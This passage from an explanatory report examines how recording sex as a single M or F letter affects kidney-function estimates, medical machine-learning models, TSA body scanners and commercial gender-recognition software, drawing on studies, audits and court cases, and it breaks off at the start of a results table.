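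Cheung and colleagues describe a 68-year-old transgender woman, on oestrogen for more than 20 years, who needed a heart scan with a dye that can harm weak kidneys. The laboratory had reported no estimate of her kidney function for 18 months, apparently because her request forms gave neither M nor F. An older version of the equation gave 45 if she was classed as female, low enough that guidelines called for intravenous fluids before the scan, and 60 if classed as male, which was not. The 2021 equation gives 48 and 64, which also fall on either side of the threshold. Cheung and colleagues recommended using the female figure, and said doctors should protect her kidneys if either figure called for it. This is sensible, since fluids are a small burden for most patients. The same caution is harder to apply to transplant eligibility, which *Gender Reassignment and the Role of the Laboratory* (2024)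 lists among the decisions that depend on the estimate, because a lower figure there can help a patient and a higher one can delay treatment.

### Which letter gives the right answer

The equations that estimate kidney function (eGFR) use sex assigned at birth, according to NIDDK's *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy*. Cheung and colleagues would instead use the male equation for anyone taking testosterone and the female equation for anyone taking feminising hormones. *Glomerular filtration rate estimation in transgender and gender-diverse adults* (Turino Miranda, Dumanski and colleagues, 2024) tested both approaches against directly measured kidney function in 24 healthy people on hormone treatment.

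The female setting was more accurate in both groups, so sex at birth worked better for transgender men and gender identity worked better for transgender women. Putting each group's median age and creatinine into the 2021 equation shows roughly how large the errors are.

| Group | Estimate as F | Estimate as M | Median measured value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 transgender men (age 23, creatinine 0.9) | 92 | 123 | 91 |
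| 14 transgender women (age 29, creatinine 0.8) | 102 | 123 | 99 |

These groups are small and made up of young, mostly white people with healthy kidneys, while the equation matters most for older people with failing kidneys. Turino Miranda and colleagues call their study exploratory. Still, the male setting gave a figure about 30 points too high for the typical transgender man in the study, a large error if a doctor uses that figure to set a dose.

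The findings for testosterone seem to conflict with a larger body of evidence. *Effects of gender affirming hormone therapy with testosterone on renal function* (Tienforti, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2025) pooled three studies with 407 people who had taken testosterone for a year. Their average estimated kidney function fell by 17 points when calculated as female, but by less than one when calculated as male. Blood levels of urea, another waste product, did not change, so Tienforti's group attributes the drop to new muscle rather than kidney damage.

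Part of the difference comes from the shape of the equation, in which the estimate falls faster once creatinine exceeds a threshold, κ, that is lower for females. If a 25-year-old's creatinine rises from 0.70 to 0.85, the female estimate falls from 123 to 97, because both values are at or above the female κ. The male estimate falls only from 131 to 124, because both are below the male κ. The male setting may avoid a false alarm during treatment but still give too high an estimate throughout.

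Van Eeghen, Pyle and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling mechanisms underlying kidney function changes during sex hormone therapy*, measured kidney function without relying on creatinine. They injected a substance and timed how fast the kidneys cleared it, before treatment and three months into it. Among 21 people starting testosterone, muscle and other lean tissue increased by 9.7 per cent, while kidney function did not change significantly. This supports the explanation that testosterone raises creatinine by adding muscle. Among 23 people starting feminising hormones, kidney function rose by 3.6 per cent and lean tissue hardly changed. This casts some doubt on the advice to switch a transgender woman to the female equation after about three months, since she may still have most of her original muscle.

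For people with a DSD, doctors have to reason from physiology, because these studies recruited transgender people. The female setting should suit a woman with complete androgen insensitivity. A man with 5-alpha-reductase deficiency who was registered as a girl and had a male-type puberty has more muscle than is typical for the female setting, so using it could make his kidneys look worse than they are. In partial androgen insensitivity, neither F nor M reliably predicts how much muscle a person has.

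Measuring cystatin C, a protein that the kidneys also filter, reduces the problem for everyone because it depends less on muscle than creatinine does. In NIDDK's equations, with creatinine alone and a level above 0.9, the estimate of kidney function is 34 per cent higher for M than for F. The gap is 19 per cent with both substances and 7 per cent with cystatin C alone. Some newer cystatin C equations leave sex out. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, a study of adults with moderate kidney disease, found that sex did not seem to influence the combined equations, and that the extra cost was modest. NIDDK prefers the combined test, especially near a decision point, but laboratories do not yet run cystatin C routinely.

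The 2021 equation also dropped the earlier adjustment for race. NIDDK explains that race does not reliably account for genetic differences, and accepts a small loss of accuracy from the change. Sex is a much better proxy for muscle than race is, so removing sex from the creatinine equation would produce larger errors. Still, the race adjustment shows that a constant can stay in a medical formula for years before doctors decide that it was standing in for something they should measure.

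### How models inherit the field

Many medical models are trained on old records, which give a patient's sex as one letter and don't note who entered it or why. In *Sex Trouble* (2022), Kendra Albert of Harvard Law School and Maggie Delano of Swarthmore College describe three mistakes researchers make when using this data.

- Sex confusion is not knowing what the field means. In older records it may hold the sex assigned at birth, the sex on legal or billing documents, or the patient's gender identity.
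- Sex obsession is treating the binary field, usually sex at birth, as the most relevant fact about a patient even when hormones, organs or experience matter more.
- Sex/gender slippage is substituting sex for gender, or the reverse, as if one could be read off the other.

One example of slippage between sex and gender is a 2017 model that used hospital records to predict suicide attempts and found "gender" to be a significant factor. The hospital system only began collecting gender identity that year, so the researchers had almost certainly used the sex field. The mistake matters because transgender people have a much higher risk of suicide. A model with only M and F cannot identify that higher risk, and a reader would wrongly conclude that it had accounted for gender.

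Another model was meant to find patients who might benefit from drugs that prevent HIV infection. Male sex was one of its six most predictive inputs, and the model identified none of the HIV cases among patients recorded as female. The M or F in a record does not show what kind of sex a person has, or with whom. A transgender woman recorded as F would be in the group where the model missed every case. The researchers could not check how well the model worked by gender identity, because there were too few new diagnoses among transgender patients.

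An error in the sex field can enter a model more than once. A hospital might train a program to predict which patients will have kidney trouble after surgery, using the sex field and the estimated filtration rate as inputs. The laboratory has already used the sex field to calculate that estimate, so an error in the field makes both inputs wrong, and they appear to confirm each other. A doctor who knows the patient can correct for this when looking at a blood test, but a doctor who sees only the program's final score probably cannot. Albert and Delano therefore want the strictest checks for software that acts without a clinician's review.

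Albert and Delano reviewed how researchers described their data. Of the studies they found that applied machine learning to health records, none explained how the sex data had been gathered. This is good evidence of carelessness, but the review did not measure how large the resulting errors were or how many patients the models harmed. The errors may be small in tasks where sex hardly matters. Albert and Delano recommend that researchers state who filled in the field, include organs and hormone status where relevant, and test the model separately on different groups. Most of this would take little effort. They also warn against assuming that sex matters in every study, and conclude that sex "is more like 'family history' than it is like 'age'".

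Data cleaning can remove the people whose records would reveal a problem. *How to Ensure Inclusivity in Large-Scale General Population Cohort Studies?* (Ballering, Burke and colleagues, 2023) describes Lifelines, a Dutch health study with more than 167,000 participants. Lifelines took each person's sex from the municipal register and discarded genetic samples that did not match, assuming that someone had mixed up the tubes. This check was reasonable, since laboratories do mix up tubes, but it also removed people whose chromosomes and registered sex really differed, such as women with complete androgen insensitivity. Anyone who trained a model on the remaining genetic data would find that chromosomes and recorded sex agreed in every participant. UK Biobank, a similar study in Britain, kept participants with such mismatches and flagged them. Lifelines now checks relatives' data to tell a mix-up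 from a real difference.

Even a dataset that excludes no one contains few people who don't fit its sex categories. Reineberg, Eckstrand and Flatt (2024), in *Exploring the relationship between cognition and mental health in intersex participants*, searched UK Biobank for people with an intersex-related main diagnosis from a hospital stay. They found 353, against 487,910 without one, though diagnoses miss many more intersex people. A model that was wrong about all 353 would lose only 0.07 percentage points of overall accuracy. A researcher who reported only that overall figure would not notice the errors.

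### Predicting sex from medical images

Some models reverse the process and predict the letter from an image. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Poplin and colleagues (2018) trained a Google model on photographs of the back of the eye. It predicted what they called "gender" with a score of 0.97, which means that, given a random man and a random woman, the model would tell which was which 97 times out of 100. Eye doctors had not known that men's retinas could be told from women's.

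In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot and colleagues (2021) reported a model that predicted the sex label correctly for 86.5 per cent of images from UK Biobank and 78.6 per cent of 252 photographs from an eye hospital. In the hospital photographs, accuracy was 85.4 per cent for healthy eyes and 69.4 per cent for eyes with disease at the centre of the retina, so the model was probably using that region. Models can also predict sex from chest X-rays, which show breast tissue and the size of the ribcage. Ryali and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning models reveal replicable, generalizable, and behaviorally relevant sex differences in human functional brain organization*, reported over 90 per cent accuracy on brain scans from about 1,500 young adults.

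The models' high accuracy shows that retinal images contain information about recorded sex. A category with no connection to the body could not be predicted so well from a retina, so the results count against any claim that recorded sex is arbitrary.

Accurate sex classifiers do not show that men and women have two distinct kinds of retina or brain. Suppose 101 features each independently point to the right sex only 60 per cent of the time. A majority vote among them would be right about 98 per cent of the time, even though men and women overlap heavily on every feature. Joel and colleagues (2015), in *Sex beyond the genitalia*, examined scans of more than 1,400 human brains and found this kind of overlap, with few brains whose features were all at the male or female end. Such overlap is consistent with a classifier that is right nine times out of ten. The scans are also stronger evidence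 for Joel's earlier argument about brains, which had rested mainly on animal studies.

The model's accuracy also cannot show that two categories are enough, because the model can only choose between two. Its labels come from the same records. In UK Biobank, according to Ballering and colleagues, the sex field mixes entries from central registries with participants' own corrections. If a model classified a woman with complete androgen insensitivity as male from her retina, it might reveal that genes on the Y chromosome affect the eye independently of testosterone. That would be a useful discovery about retinas, but it would not show that her record was wrong.

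### Separate fields or a stricter one

*Sex and gender should not be conflated in medical data*, an editorial by the doctors Margaret McCartney and Susan Bewley, appeared in the BMJ on 25 April 2025, nine days after the UK Supreme Court's ruling on the word "woman". It argues that health services have mixed sex and gender in some datasets, which makes the data less reliable and may compromise care. "The target of any sex question should be sex", McCartney and Bewley write, by which they mean male or female, with a few people who have a recognised variation. Bewley had already warned of avoidable harm if laboratories choose a normal range from a patient's gender without knowing their sex or hormone prescriptions, in a 2021 statement included in the University of St Andrews' *Medics should treat gender and sex differently*.

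A field with two possible meanings is worse than either meaning alone. In the kidney figures, an M could mean a man with a man's muscles or a transgender man whose kidney function the male equation overestimates by 30 points. But recording sex at birth would not have been enough, because it gave the worse estimate for the transgender women. A doctor would also have needed their hormone history.

*Recording sex and gender data in clinical settings* (Datta, 2025), a reply to the editorial, argues that sex at birth is itself a proxy for chromosomes, hormones and organs, and that clinics should collect both sex and gender, each with more than two options. Datta's best example is that statisticians calculated death rates from cervical cancer using all women, including those who no longer had a cervix after a hysterectomy. By one estimate, correcting this almost doubled the rate for black women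 in the United States. A list of each patient's organs would help far more people than the transgender and intersex patients the dispute is usually about.

The most detailed technical proposal comes from HL7, an organisation that writes the standards hospitals use to exchange records. Its Gender Harmony project replaces the single letter with five separate elements:

- gender identity
- recorded sex or gender, an entry copied from a document such as a birth certificate or insurance card
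- sex parameter for clinical use, which tells staff or software whether to apply male or female settings
- the name to use
- pronouns

The clinical parameter can be attached to any type of record, including a single test order, while gender identity belongs to the person. A doctor treating the transgender man with chest pain could order troponin with the female setting and haemoglobin with the male one without changing his recorded gender identity or his documents. Cheung and colleagues had noted that existing systems make this difficult because one letter has to cover every test in a visit. The Australian government lists the guide as an active standard, and *Standardising Gender and Sex Data Collection in Clinical Care and Research* (Zwickl and Cheung, 2026) calls for standard sex and gender fields in Australia.

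Gender Harmony and the BMJ editorial both separate sex from gender, but they differ over whether one permanent sex entry can serve all clinical purposes. The evidence on blood tests favours HL7's approach, at least for people on hormones and people with a DSD. But that approach requires someone to choose the right setting for each order, and busy staff already dismiss alerts unread. Cheung and colleagues also warn that printing both male and female ranges on a report, or marking a patient as transgender, could lead to confusion and discrimination.

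Most software is far from either proposal. *Sex, sexual orientation, and gender identity data collection* (2024), a survey of 41 American record systems, found that 22 had a distinct field for sex assigned at birth, 25 collected gender identity, and 17 had an inventory of organs. Three recorded intersex status, and only one of those kept it separate from sex at birth. None had a field for the patient's specific intersex condition, so a doctor would have to look in the notes for a diagnosis such as androgen insensitivity.

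In 2025, after Executive Order 14168, the US federal office that certifies health software removed gender identity and sexual orientation from its core list of patient data and kept sex. Hospitals can still record gender identity, but software companies have less reason to build a field for it.

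## Airport body scanners

Until 2023, security officers at American airports classified each traveller as male or female by glancing at them and pressing a blue or pink button. The scanner's software then checked the scan against what it was programmed to treat as normal for a body of that sex.

### From the scan to the search

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, calls its body scanners "advanced imaging technology". A traveller steps inside and raises both arms. Antennas sweep around the body and send out millimetre waves, which are short radio waves that pass through clothing and bounce off skin and solid objects. A computer turns the reflections into a three-dimensional map of the body's surface.

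Software then checks the map for hidden objects. An explosive can have almost any shape, so the software looks for places where the surface differs from its model of a human body. The screen shows the same plain outline of a person for everyone and highlights any area that caused an alarm, such as the chest or groin. An officer then pats down that area and may test for traces of explosives.

*Aviation Security* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, describes two points at which screening depended on the traveller's gender. Before the scan, the officer pressed the button that matched the traveller's apparent gender. After an alarm, an officer of the same gender as the traveller did the pat-down. Travellers could usually ask for a pat-down instead of a scan, although EPIC, a privacy group, noted in a 2016 court petition that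 the TSA had reserved the right to insist on the scanner. Travellers who refused the scan avoided the button, but someone still had to decide who should search them.

### Two buttons and one body

In June 2017 Sasha Costanza-Chock, a researcher affiliated with MIT, was flying home from Detroit and expected to set off the body scanner (Costanza-Chock, 2018, *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination*). Costanza-Chock is nonbinary and transgender and looks feminine, so officers usually pressed the scanner's female button. The software then detected more at the groin than the female setting allowed for. If an officer pressed the male button, it detected more at the chest than the male setting allowed for.

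The table extends this explanation to other bodies. It shows where the software would raise an alarm if the traveller were carrying nothing.

| Outward body | Female button | Male button |
|---|---|---|
| Breasts, no penis | none | chest |
| Penis, no breasts | groin | none |
| Breasts and a penis | groin | chest |

The officer pressed the button that suited Costanza-Chock's appearance, and the software detected a real difference from the body shape set by that button, so no step contained an obvious mistake. The misclassification happened because one button set the expected shape of both the chest and the groin. Separate settings would have fitted Costanza-Chock, much as HL7's proposal lets doctors choose a setting for each blood test. But officers could hardly ask every traveller about both. Costanza-Chock calls the arrangement sociotechnical, meaning that people, rules and tools produce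 the result together.

The scanner responds to outward shape, so it causes problems for different people than a chromosome test does. A woman with complete androgen insensitivity has XY chromosomes, but she would pass the scanner if the officer pressed the female button. A man with XXY chromosomes and enlarged breasts might set off a chest alarm when scanned as male. Groups that GAO interviewed also mentioned the prosthetic devices that some transgender travellers wear, which can set off the scanner whichever button the officer presses.

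Costanza-Chock was reasoning from experience, without access to the software, and the account is slightly inconsistent. In one sentence the screen highlights the chest and groin, and in a later one only the groin, which fits the explanation better. But officers gave GAO much the same account, saying that transgender travellers could trigger alarms at the chest and groin, depending on the nature of their transition, and that pressing the wrong button could also lead to extra screening. Lead officers at one airport said anything that differed from the standard algorithm would register as a threat.

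The alarm in Detroit led to a second classification, because an officer had to search Costanza-Chock. A male officer announced "I'll do it!" and walked over. A female officer stopped him, asked which of them Costanza-Chock preferred, and did the search herself while a line of travellers watched. Costanza-Chock could honestly have answered "neither", but the procedure didn't allow for that answer.

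Some searches went beyond a pat-down. ProPublica reported that a scanner at Fort Lauderdale airport highlighted the groin of Olivia, a transgender woman, in September 2017. On earlier trips, a pat-down at the checkpoint had satisfied officers, but this time they were still not satisfied after a pat-down and a test of her hands for explosive residue.

### Complaints, surveys and audits

For years, TSA did not collect figures from all its airports on how many alarms the scanners raised, where on the body they occurred, or which travellers they affected, so GAO relied on interviews. Supervisors at all four airports it visited, and officers in all 12 of its discussion groups, had seen frequent alarms on transgender travellers, people in religious headwear or people with coarse hair. A representative of the Sikh Coalition told Congress that Sikhs were virtually certain to get extra screening because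 of their turbans.

GAO also cites a 2015 survey of 27,715 transgender people in the United States. Of the 53 per cent who had gone through airport security in the previous year, 43 per cent, or about 6,300 people, reported at least one problem there related to their gender identity or expression. The following year, TSA received 131 complaints about the screening of transgender passengers.

People chose whether to take the survey, so 43 per cent may be too high for transgender travellers in general, and some of the problems will not have involved a scanner. Still, the number of complaints is clearly a severe undercount. If only one in ten of those 6,300 people had complained, TSA would have received nearly five times as many complaints as it did.

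Travellers had 180 days to complain, but officials told GAO that airports could delete checkpoint video, a main source of evidence, after as little as 14 days. Even a successful complaint might change little. In 2019 TSA accepted a man's complaint that an officer had misidentified his gender, but decided this was not discrimination and sent refresher training to staff at the airport.

### Why designers wanted to know the traveller's sex

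The button had a security purpose. In December 2009 a man tried to detonate explosives hidden in his underwear on a flight to Detroit, so scanners need to check the groin. But the software also has to allow for ordinary anatomy, and men and women differ most in the areas it must check.

Suppose the software ignores a bulge at the groin of up to 50 cubic centimetres on a woman and 250 on a man (these figures are invented). If the software had no setting for the traveller's sex, its designer would have to choose one limit for everyone. The lower limit would raise an alarm on most men, and the higher one would let a woman hide an extra 200 cubic centimetres of explosive. The button avoided this choice for nearly everyone, but it worked badly for people whose bodies matched neither setting.

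The button was an incomplete safeguard because it depended on an officer's glance. An officer who mistook a woman for a man would have screened her under the looser limit at the groin. Still, information about a traveller's anatomy does let software distinguish bodies from objects more precisely, and any replacement for the button had to make up for losing that information.

### One button instead of two

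TSA announced on 31 March 2022 that it would introduce gender-neutral scanning later that year (TSA 2022). GAO reports that in the meantime, from June 2022, officers could press the other button and scan a traveller again if the scanner had highlighted a sensitive area and the traveller said the first button was wrong. This helped a woman whom an officer had taken for a man, but not someone in the last row of the table, for whom both buttons lead to an alarm.

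The new software took longer than planned. Leidos, which makes the scanners, was to supply an AI-based algorithm for more than 1,000 machines, according to Passenger Terminal Today. TSA finished installing it at about 340 airports in June 2023. Officers now press a single "scan" button and no longer select a sex for each passenger.

The public descriptions give much less detail about how the software now assesses a body. It may apply one broad range to everyone, or it may use the rest of the scan to estimate what to expect at the chest and groin. In the second case, it could still raise alarms on people with an unusual combination of traits, even though officers no longer press a male or female button. An early trial suggests that the software was hard to adjust. At the first two airports, it led to more groin pat-downs. TSA told GAO that it had fixed this and that later tests found no statistically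 significant increase. That result does not show that groin pat-downs became less common.

Pat-downs overall became much rarer. *Aviation Security* (Sherman 2023), GAO's testimony to Congress, reports that about 52 per cent of passengers received a pat-down in the agency's 2022 assessment, compared with 25 to 27 per cent at 20 airports with the new software in May and June 2023. This before-and-after comparison has no control group, but a fall of half is too large to dismiss, and GAO later noted that it had lasted through the 2024 fiscal year.

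Transgender people are a small minority of passengers, so most of the 52 per cent must have had other causes, such as loose clothing, sequins or hair. The overall rate could halve even if the scanners had not improved for people in the last row of the table. TSA's new form records whether a traveller has a disability, and GAO accepted the extra data collection as sufficient. But GAO's recommendation that TSA check whether its screening complies with its own non-discrimination policies remained open.

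The change's effect on detection is less clear. Austin Gould, a TSA official, told a House subcommittee in 2023 that the new software halved false alarms and detected threats better, according to Defense Daily's *New Algorithm To Lower False Alarms In Body Scanners Is Effective*. If so, fewer searches did not mean weaker security. Outsiders cannot check this, because the standards for detection and false alarms are classified. The claim also compares the new software with the old, and the new software might do better still if it knew each traveller's sex. Sherman adds that in 2023 TSA was still developing a test to show whether its body scanners kept meeting their detection requirements after years of use.

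### Who may search whom since 2025

Executive Order 14168, which recognises only two sexes, changed the rules for pat-downs within weeks. The button does not seem to have returned. GAO's later updates on TSA's progress mention no plan to bring it back, and report that TSA planned further software updates for 2026 that had reduced alarms in tests. On 21 May 2025 DHS replaced the word "gender" with "sex" throughout TSA's regulations, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS promulgates final rule to replace "gender" with "sex" in TSA regulations*.

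The rules on who carries out pat-downs changed much more. Since 2021 TSA had assigned officers work that matched their gender identity. It issued a new directive under the executive order around 7 February 2025, according to the *Mittereder v. Mullin et al Amended Complaint* (2026). View from the Wing's *New Trump Administration Policy Bars Trans TSA Screeners From Patting Down Passengers* quotes TSA's statement that male officers would search male passengers and female officers would search female passengers. A spokesperson told Fox News that this applied regardless of an officer's gender identity or transition (*Tricia McLaughlin says TSA agents are sleeping in their cars*). Internal documents, which the Associated Press obtained and WSB-TV carried, based pat-downs on the "biological sex" of both the officer and the passenger. They barred transgender officers from doing pat-downs and from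 acting as the witness that some searches require.

TSA can apply this rule more easily to its staff than to travellers. It holds its officers' personnel and medical records, but an officer at a checkpoint can't look up a stranger's sex at birth, and since February 2022 the agency had told staff to disregard gender when checking identity documents. Officers must presumably judge most travellers by their appearance, as they did when choosing between the two scanner buttons. If they applied the rule strictly, a female officer would have to search a bearded transgender man. About a quarter of passengers still received a pat-down in 2023, so officers still had many people to classify after the buttons were removed.

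Danielle Mittereder, a transgender woman whom TSA hired in June 2024, challenged the directive. It barred her from searching female travellers at Washington Dulles airport, which was a significant part of her job. Pay and promotion at the agency depend on doing pat-downs, according to Opheim's (2025) case summary, *Mittereder v. Noem*.

On 7 December 2026, Judge Michael Nachmanoff ruled that the TSA had discriminated against Danielle Mittereder, a transgender officer, because of her sex, in breach of Title VII, the federal law against discrimination at work. "Danielle Mittereder wants to do her job. All of it," he wrote (quoted in Davis, 2026, *Judge Finds TSA Discriminated Against Trans Officer in Landmark Ruling*). A jury will decide damages.

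The best argument for the directive concerns the traveller's privacy. A pat-down can include the chest and inner thighs, and the same-sex rule exists because many people care who touches them there. Some women who ask for a female officer will mean someone who was female at birth, and a traveller can't easily refuse a search. But the government had little evidence of such objections. It cited only four complaints among more than 500 million passengers, according to *Judge Rules Transgender TSA Agents Can Perform Pat Downs* (Schlappig, 2026). Complaints undercount problems at checkpoints, as the 2015 survey showed, and some travellers would not have known that their officer was transgender. Even if the undercount were severe, though, objections would still be rare.

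The ruling applies only to Mittereder, who sued as an individual, according to CLG News' *Biden-appointed judge orders DHS to let transgender TSA officer pat down women* (2026), which reposts a Fox News report. Schlappig overstates the ruling by describing it as letting transgender officers in general resume pat-downs. The judge left open what relief Mittereder should receive and gave her 14 days to tell the court whether she needed further proceedings.

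## Software that reads gender from faces

Automatic gender recognition (AGR) is software that labels a person male or female from a face, voice, body or name. Most of it works on photographs of faces. It does the same job as the officer who glanced at a traveller before pressing a scanner button, but it can process thousands of people who never learn that they were classified.

Shops and advertisers use this software to count customers or to choose what to show them. For one International Women's Day, a transport company in Berlin used it in some ticket machines to decide who counted as a woman and would get a discount, according to VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software*.

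### From photographs to a label

Developers start by collecting photographs, often from the web, and then need a label for each one. Annotators may guess from the face, or developers may copy the sex from an identity record or infer it from a first name. An annotator's guess records how someone looks, a document records what an official entered years earlier, and a name reflects what the parents or the person chose. In the finished dataset they all go into one column, usually headed "gender" and filled with "male" and "female".

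Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025), in *Fairness Through Feedback*, describe four steps in classifying a face by gender. The program finds the face and crops away the rest, then corrects the size, angle and lighting so that photographs are comparable. Next it turns the picture into a list of numbers that describe its features, such as the spacing of points around the eyes and mouth. Finally, it uses those numbers to assign a gender. It is unclear which facial features matter most, and hairstyle seems to affect the result even in programs that are supposed to use only the face.

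In most recent systems, a neural network does the last two steps together. It produces a score, which a formula converts to a number p between 0 and 1, with values near 1 standing for male. During training, a program calculates a penalty, which is −ln(p) if the photograph's label is male and −ln(1 − p) if it is female. For a photograph labeled male, the penalty is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. The program adjusts the network slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection many times.

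The penalty depends only on the label. If an annotator took a transgender man for a woman, training makes the network more likely to output "female" for faces like his. A photograph of someone who was neither a man nor a woman still had one of the two labels, so its penalty is lowest at one end of the scale. For the same reason, a p of 0.9 means roughly that nine in ten similar faces in the training collection had a male label, not that the person has a 90 per cent chance of being male.

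Finally, the developer sets a cut-off that turns the score into "male" or "female". Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation*, show how much this choice can matter. They used CLIP, a general model trained on 400 million captioned pictures, which measures how well a sentence matches a picture. For each of 11,299 smartphone photographs, they measured the match with sentences such as "a face photograph of a man" and subtracted the match with the same sentences about a woman. They counted a result above zero as male and anything else as female.

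Their best version classified 95.5 per cent of whole faces correctly. They then tried crops that showed only the eyes, first with the cut-off at zero and then with the cut-off that gave the best balance between men and women on other photographs.

| Cut-off for photographs of the eyes | Men labelled male | Women labelled female | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 98.8% | 54.9% | 75.6% |
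| Adjusted | 82.5% | 87.6% | 85.3% |

Both rows use the same model and photographs, and only the cut-off score differs. Changing it cut the share of women labelled male from 45 to 12 per cent and raised the share of men labelled female from 1 to 17.5 per cent. On whole faces the change made little difference, because the scores of men and women barely overlapped. Where scores do overlap, whoever sets the cut-off decides how many more women to mislabel in order to mislabel fewer men.

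### Two labels and an "unsure" option

In an invented example, a classifier labels each of 10,000 people as a man or a woman. Of these people, 9,900 are men or women and 100 are non-binary, meaning that they do not identify simply as either. If the classifier is right about 99 per cent of the men and women, it makes 99 mistakes among them. It also mislabels all 100 non-binary people, because neither label is right for them. Its overall accuracy is 98 per cent.

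If engineers then fixed the 99 mistakes, accuracy would rise to 99 per cent, but all 100 non-binary people would still be mislabelled. Better photographs and larger networks can't help, because none of the possible outputs is correct for them. Errors about a smaller group affect the overall figure less, as with the intersex participants in UK Biobank.

An "unsure" option needs two cut-offs instead of one. Suppose the software now outputs "female" when p is below 0.1, "male" when it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. If 300 of the men and women fall in between, including 60 of the 99 it used to mislabel, the number of men and women with wrong labels drops to 39, but 240 who used to be labelled correctly now get no label.

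The effect on the 100 non-binary people depends on their faces. If half of them score in the middle, 50 avoid a wrong label. If the software sorts their faces as easily as everyone else's, only about three avoid one, and the other 97 get a confident wrong answer. Even for those three, "unsure" describes the software's failure to sort a photograph, not the person's gender, and someone still has to decide whether to ask the person, guess, or turn them away.

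*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) used InternVL2, a model that answers questions about pictures, to label 5,675,715 people in AI-generated images as "female", "male", "nonbinary" or "unclear/cannot tell". The model answered "nonbinary" 332 times, about once in 17,000. People in generated images have no gender identity, so those 332 labels can't be right or wrong. The researchers also inspected a sample of images in which the model had recognised nobody's gender. They found people in shadow, people too small or blurred to make out, isolated body parts, infants and non-human creatures. The "unclear" answer mostly picked out poor pictures rather than people whom the other labels did not fit.

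*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) examined ten commercial services. Eight returned a gender, always as one of two values. Three of those eight, including Microsoft's and that of the Chinese company Face++, gave the label without a score, so customers could not set a second cut-off to mark some results as "unsure".

When services did give a score, the chosen label always scored at least 0.5, as expected when two scores add up to one. Clarifai scored a young woman standing next to a statue 0.500002 for one label and 0.49997 for the other. Without the scores, a customer could not tell her result from one scored 0.99. But errors can also come with high scores. Clarifai mislabelled a woman with a ponytail and a leather jacket with a confidence of 0.951.

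Many of these companies also sell image labelling, which avoids the forced choice by scoring each of thousands of words separately, so a picture can be labelled both "man" and "woman", or neither. Microsoft's labels for a muscular transgender man in glasses included both. This hardly describes him better, but image labelling can at least label someone "person" without a gender.

### What researchers meant by gender

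*The Misgendering Machines* (Os Keyes, 2018) examined how the people who build these systems understand gender. Keyes, a transgender researcher in human-computer interaction, searched the full archives of the seven pattern recognition journals and conferences with the highest h-index, a measure of how heavily other researchers cite them. By reading abstracts, Keyes found 28 papers that worked on gender recognition and 30 that used it to test a more general method, all published between 1995 and 2017.

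Keyes then checked each paper for three assumptions, stated or implied. The table gives the share of papers that made each one.

| Assumption about gender | Papers focused on gender | Papers using it as a test case | All 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has only two categories | 92.9% | 96.7% | 94.8% |
| It cannot change | 71.4% | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| It is physical | 82.1% | 40.0% | 60.3% |

A paper counted as binary if it described gender as a two-way problem, or if it listed only two labels without mentioning that any might be missing. Only three of the 58 did neither. The figures in the other rows are lower mostly because the remaining papers did not discuss whether gender can change or is related to the body, not because their authors believed that it can change or is unrelated to the body.

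One of Keyes's examples of the second assumption is a paper that includes this comment on a photograph tagged as female: "We suspect it is a man in a wig!" The researchers did not consider that the person might be a transgender woman, or that the tag might be right.

One person did all the coding, and much of it depended on inference. Engineers who test an algorithm on a dataset with two labels may have no view about gender, so the percentages are better evidence of the assumptions built into the software than of what its developers believe. Keyes also covered only the most cited venues, but the papers there were so alike that Keyes doubted others would differ much.

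Keyes found the same assumptions among researchers who used the finished software. Twelve papers had applied it to people, mostly users of social networks. None mentioned transgender people or any limit to the software's categories. One compared the labels with how Twitter users described themselves. Of 2,433 users who called themselves something like "wife" or "mother", the software labelled 82 per cent as female. Of 2,033 who used words like "husband" or "dad", it labelled 86 per cent as male. It contradicted about one person in six, even though the comparison included only people whose words fitted the two labels.

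Engineers had proposed using the software to speed up searches for a face by skipping everyone of the other gender, and to raise an alarm when someone of the "wrong" gender entered a toilet or changing room. In a report on how well such programs perform, the US standards agency NIST warned that labelling a man as female "could result in allowing suspicious or threatening activity". Keyes compares this to campaigners' arguments for laws restricting which toilets transgender people may use. If the software failed to recognise a transgender woman as a woman, she would set off such an alarm and have to explain herself.

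### The audits of 2018 and 2019

In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested the gender classifiers of Microsoft, IBM and Face++. They assembled 1,270 faces of members of parliament, balanced by sex and skin tone so that good results for one group could not hide bad results for another. Quaresmini and Zanotti report error rates as high as 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women, against 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men.

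According to Scheuerman and colleagues, Muthukumar's team later found that neither skin type nor hair length predicted the errors, and that the eyes, cheeks and lips mattered most. This suggests that the programs may have relied partly on make-up.

A follow-up audit found that Amazon's Rekognition service labelled darker-skinned women as men 31 per cent of the time, according to VentureBeat. Amazon replied that the test did not represent how customers used the product, and that analysing a face for general features, such as a beard or gender, is a different task from recognising whose face it is. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2019) accepted that some systems had done worse on darker and female faces, but called the audit misleading because it ignored the confidence score attached to each label. ITIF pointed to Amazon's advice to use a threshold of 99 per cent.

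A strict threshold would reduce the errors, but it would also leave more faces without a label, probably more often among the groups with the most errors. Customers have to know about the threshold and apply it, and they could not apply one if the service returned no score.

*Gender Shades* kept the software's two categories and tested whether it recognised women as women. Scheuerman and colleagues tested the categories themselves. They needed photographs of people who had stated their own gender, so they used Instagram, where users tag their own pictures. Seven acquaintances, all queer, transgender or non-binary, supplied 24 words for gender. The researchers chose seven of the words as hashtags and collected 350 photographs for each, 2,450 in all. They kept only clear pictures of a single face, at least three-quarters visible and without heavy filters.

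They ran the photographs through four services and counted how often the label matched the hashtag, treating #transman as male and #transwoman as female.

| Service | #woman | #man | #transwoman | #transman | #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
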